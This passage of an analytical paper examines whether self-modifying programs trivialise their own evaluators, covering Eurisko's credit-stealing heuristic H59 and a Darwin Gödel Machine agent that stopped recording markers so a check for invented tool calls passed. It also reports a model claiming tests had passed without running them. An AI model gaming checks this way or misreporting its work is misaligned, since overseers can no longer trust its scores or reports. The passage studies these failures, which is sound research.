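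The system also relied on the benchmark's verifier to discover which accepted results were wrong. Without it, the system would need some other sign that an evaluator had a gap. Li and colleagues tested one option afterwards, flagging every accepted result that differed from the stronger model's. This would have caught all three errors but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct results.

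## Cases from self-modifying programs

In all of those experiments, fixed rules limited how a grader could change. Eurisko, an early machine learning program, started with no such limits. *EURISKO* (1983) describes how Lenat built it to discover new ideas in areas such as mathematics, circuit design and a war game about fleets of spaceships.

Eurisko worked by heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying to generalise any operation it had often used successfully. It stored heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, as records with named slots, so heuristics could examine, change and create other heuristics.

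### How Eurisko scored its own rules

Each record in Eurisko had a worth score between 0 and 1000, and records about things in the world could have two. For the energy gun, a weapon in the war game, the first score measured how useful the gun was on a ship, and the second measured how useful the record had been to Eurisko. The second score depended on factors such as how little computing time the record had wasted and how many interesting analogies it had led to.

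Both of the gun's scores started at 500. Simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless, so the first score fell to 100. Eurisko also looked for analogies between the gun and other weapons, but this produced little of use, so the second score fell to 400. Heuristics had scores too, and Eurisko preferred those with a higher worth, other things being equal.

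Eurisko could also detect when a change to a heuristic had made it worse. The heuristic H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant to a task. Eurisko made a variant by replacing "and" with "or" in this test, so that a task had to meet only one of the conditions. The variant passed the test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than H12. Eurisko deleted it and created several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in such tests.

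Loosening a test in this way is a step towards a test that everything passes. Eurisko could detect the problem because it had a second, stricter test of relevance that the change had not altered.

### The heuristic that took credit

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat couldn't at first see why. He watched it closely and found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 listed itself as one of the discoverers.

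Johnson's article *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), which draws on interviews with Lenat, gives a slightly different account. In this version, the heuristic searched the new concepts for those with the highest worth and put its own name in the slots that recorded their creators, but did nothing else useful.

This was reward hacking rather than evaluator trivialisation, because Eurisko's scores still ranked some conjectures above others, and H59 relied on this ranking to find the valuable ones. The record of who had discovered what was false. If a useful heuristic finds a conjecture worth 900, and every listed discoverer gets credit for it, the falsely listed H59 gets as much credit as the real discoverer. The rule for giving credit works as before but receives false information, as when a chess agent rigs its sensors to show a win.

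If the trick had spread until every heuristic listed itself as a discoverer of every valuable conjecture, all the heuristics would have received the same credit, and the credits would no longer have shown which ones were useful. Lenat found this type of manipulation hard to prevent, but he doesn't describe it spreading this far.

Johnson writes that the heuristic had in effect "learned how to cheat". The phrase is figurative, because neither account suggests that H59 predicted its own score. Eurisko produced many new heuristics, and this one happened to score well.

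### Why some code had to be out of reach

A check for false credit would not have been enough to stop heuristics like H59. They had access to all of Eurisko's code, so they could have altered the check and any second check that protected it. Lenat therefore set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

This protection also prevented Eurisko from improving the protected part. In practice, the loss may have been small. Lenat had made the code that controlled Eurisko's search editable so that the program could improve it, but he reports that its attempts always led to bugs.

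Protecting the scoring code isn't enough if the program can falsify the records that this code reads. A protected routine that used the list of discoverers without checking it would have kept rewarding H59. The protected code must also control which parts of the program can add names to the list, or check each name against what actually happened.

Another bug came closer to emptying Eurisko's judgement. During what Lenat calls a daring but ill-advised experiment, Eurisko created a heuristic that rated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and called for their deletion. Because it gave them all the same rating, it could not distinguish good ones from bad ones, though it still ranked them below the heuristics that people had written. Luckily, the new heuristic was also machine-made, and Eurisko deleted it among the first. Had it survived longer, Eurisko might have lost everything it had learned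 about how to learn.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models have since made it much easier for programs to make useful changes to their own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with practical tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives it instructions and tools. It then repeats three steps:

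1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent could change its tools, instructions and workflow, but not the language model, the test tasks, or the rules for storing agents and choosing which to modify next. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from existing Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

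These fixed parts protect the search from a trivial evaluator inside an agent. Suppose an agent made several attempts at each task and used its own scoring function to choose one. If it changed this function to "return 1", its choice would become arbitrary. It would probably solve fewer tasks and so score lower on the external test.

### The run that disabled a check

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When given a very long record of earlier work, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result. For example, it might write that all the tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

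The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2, averaged over three tasks. An agent earned the first point on a task by showing no sign of the fault, and could then earn more if it used tools every time it called the model. To help detect the fault, the agent's program put special markers in the record whenever the model really used a tool. The scoring code searched for these markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool call.

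The run lasted 150 rounds. One agent averaged 1.67 out of 2. Its ancestors had tried several real remedies, such as removing imaginary tool calls from the model's text. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two changes to the original code. It had stopped recording the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The scoring code therefore found no markers in the model's text, but the model could still invent tool calls.

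Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking" and compare it to reward hacking. The comparison is apt because the scoring code still worked. It ranked the wrong agent first because that agent had removed true evidence that the code relied on. H59, by contrast, had added false evidence to the record.

The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents during self-modification, and they found that objective hacking happened more often without this precaution. But hiding the code couldn't prevent it altogether, because the agents still controlled the records that the code checked.

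The change did make one part of the evaluation trivial, because the check for imitated tool calls now gave the same result whether or not the model invented them. The same would be true for any descendant that kept the change. As with a locked delusion box, the researchers could repair this without touching the scoring code, here by restoring the markers.

It isn't clear whether the language model that wrote the change meant to defeat the check. Comments in the new code describe the change as a switch to a more structured way of recording tool use. The agent would have received the same perfect score if the model had made an honest mistake. The experiment therefore shows that a search can reward removing a check, but not that an agent decided to remove one to raise its score.

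Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems could include an unmodifiable part that evaluates the rest and can stop it. Lenat adopted a similar solution for Eurisko.

### Whether any program has revised its own criterion

Koch lists no uncontroversial artificial case of a system revising the criterion by which it judges its own changes. Elsewhere in the paper, he makes the slightly weaker claim that there are few uncontroversial cases in which the system's representation of its criterion helps to cause the revision. He doesn't count the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its criteria for selecting agents come from outside the system.

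Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine changed some of their own criteria. In the Polyglot run, an agent preferred whichever of its successful attempts at a task passed the most tests. A later edit broke ties in favour of the attempt with fewer error messages. This made the agent's judgement finer, the opposite of trivialisation. But the rule selected solutions to programming tasks, not changes to the agent, so it falls outside Koch's evaluative regime. The benchmark still determined each modified agent's score.

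Eurisko is a stronger candidate. When it created a heuristic against replacing "and" with "or", it gained a new standard for judging later changes to its heuristics. But at first it followed the new standard only some of the time, and it kept records of how well the standard performed. Whether the standard survived therefore depended partly on Eurisko's existing methods of evaluation.

Lenat also did some of the evaluating himself. While Eurisko was designing fleets for the war game, he reviewed its work after about every 12 hours of computing, deleting heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. When the program won a national tournament in 1981, he gave himself 60% of the credit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats Schmidhuber's 1987 argument that Eurisko's success depended heavily on its user as an external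 source of evaluation. If the system includes only the program, then it could not revise the part of its criterion that Lenat supplied.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two newer systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. In Koch's terms, this procedure is a mechanism, not a criterion. A system could completely change how it produces new versions and still keep the ones that do best on the same test.

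The Red Queen Gödel Machine, described in the previous section, comes closer to refuting Koch's claim, because it replaces the evaluators that grade its agents. A fixed set of examples with known verdicts decides which evaluator takes over. The system therefore changes its own criterion if that means the standard for grading agents, but not if it means the standard for choosing evaluators. Koch assigns changes under a fixed higher criterion to a lower regime, so none of these systems clearly refutes his claim.

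This way of counting makes the claim hard to refute, because the evaluative lock means that every controlled revision relies on some stable criterion. But Koch allows that a criterion that stays fixed during one revision may become the target of a later one, so a clear case would need at least two stages. For example, a system might first use its fixed examples to choose a new evaluator, and later replace the examples.

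Zhang and colleagues propose letting agents edit the rules for storing agents and choosing which to modify, which the researchers kept fixed because their computing budget was limited. Under the present rules, agents with higher scores are more likely to have descendants. If an agent changed the rules so that the system selected agents at random, their scores would still differ but would no longer affect the search.

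### How much a few cases can show

There are few cases, and the people who built the programs chose them because they were interesting. Lenat presents H59 and the heuristic that deleted itself as examples of "strange" bugs, and Zhang and colleagues present the disabled check as an example of objective hacking. Neither Lenat nor Zhang and colleagues were trying to measure how often such failures occur. The people who built the programs also found and explained the failures. Johnson's article isn't an independent check on H59, because he relied partly on information from Lenat.

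Eurisko's results are also hard to reproduce. The work on the war game alone took 1,300 hours of computing, and its course depended on which heuristics Lenat deleted or rewarded. Someone who ran the same program but made different choices might never see H59. The Darwin Gödel Machine is easier to study because Zhang and colleagues promised to publish its code and the full history of its changes. But a main run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, and a second run may not produce the same failure because the language models' output varies.

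Reports of this kind are also more likely to include reward hacking than evaluator trivialisation. H59 attracted attention because its score was so high, and the agent that disabled the check had a perfect score. A program whose evaluator had become constant might only seem to have stopped making progress, and its builder might fix it as an ordinary bug without writing about it. Some of the bugs that followed Eurisko's changes to its own control code could have been cases of evaluator trivialisation. The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that self-modifying programs don't trivialise their evaluators.
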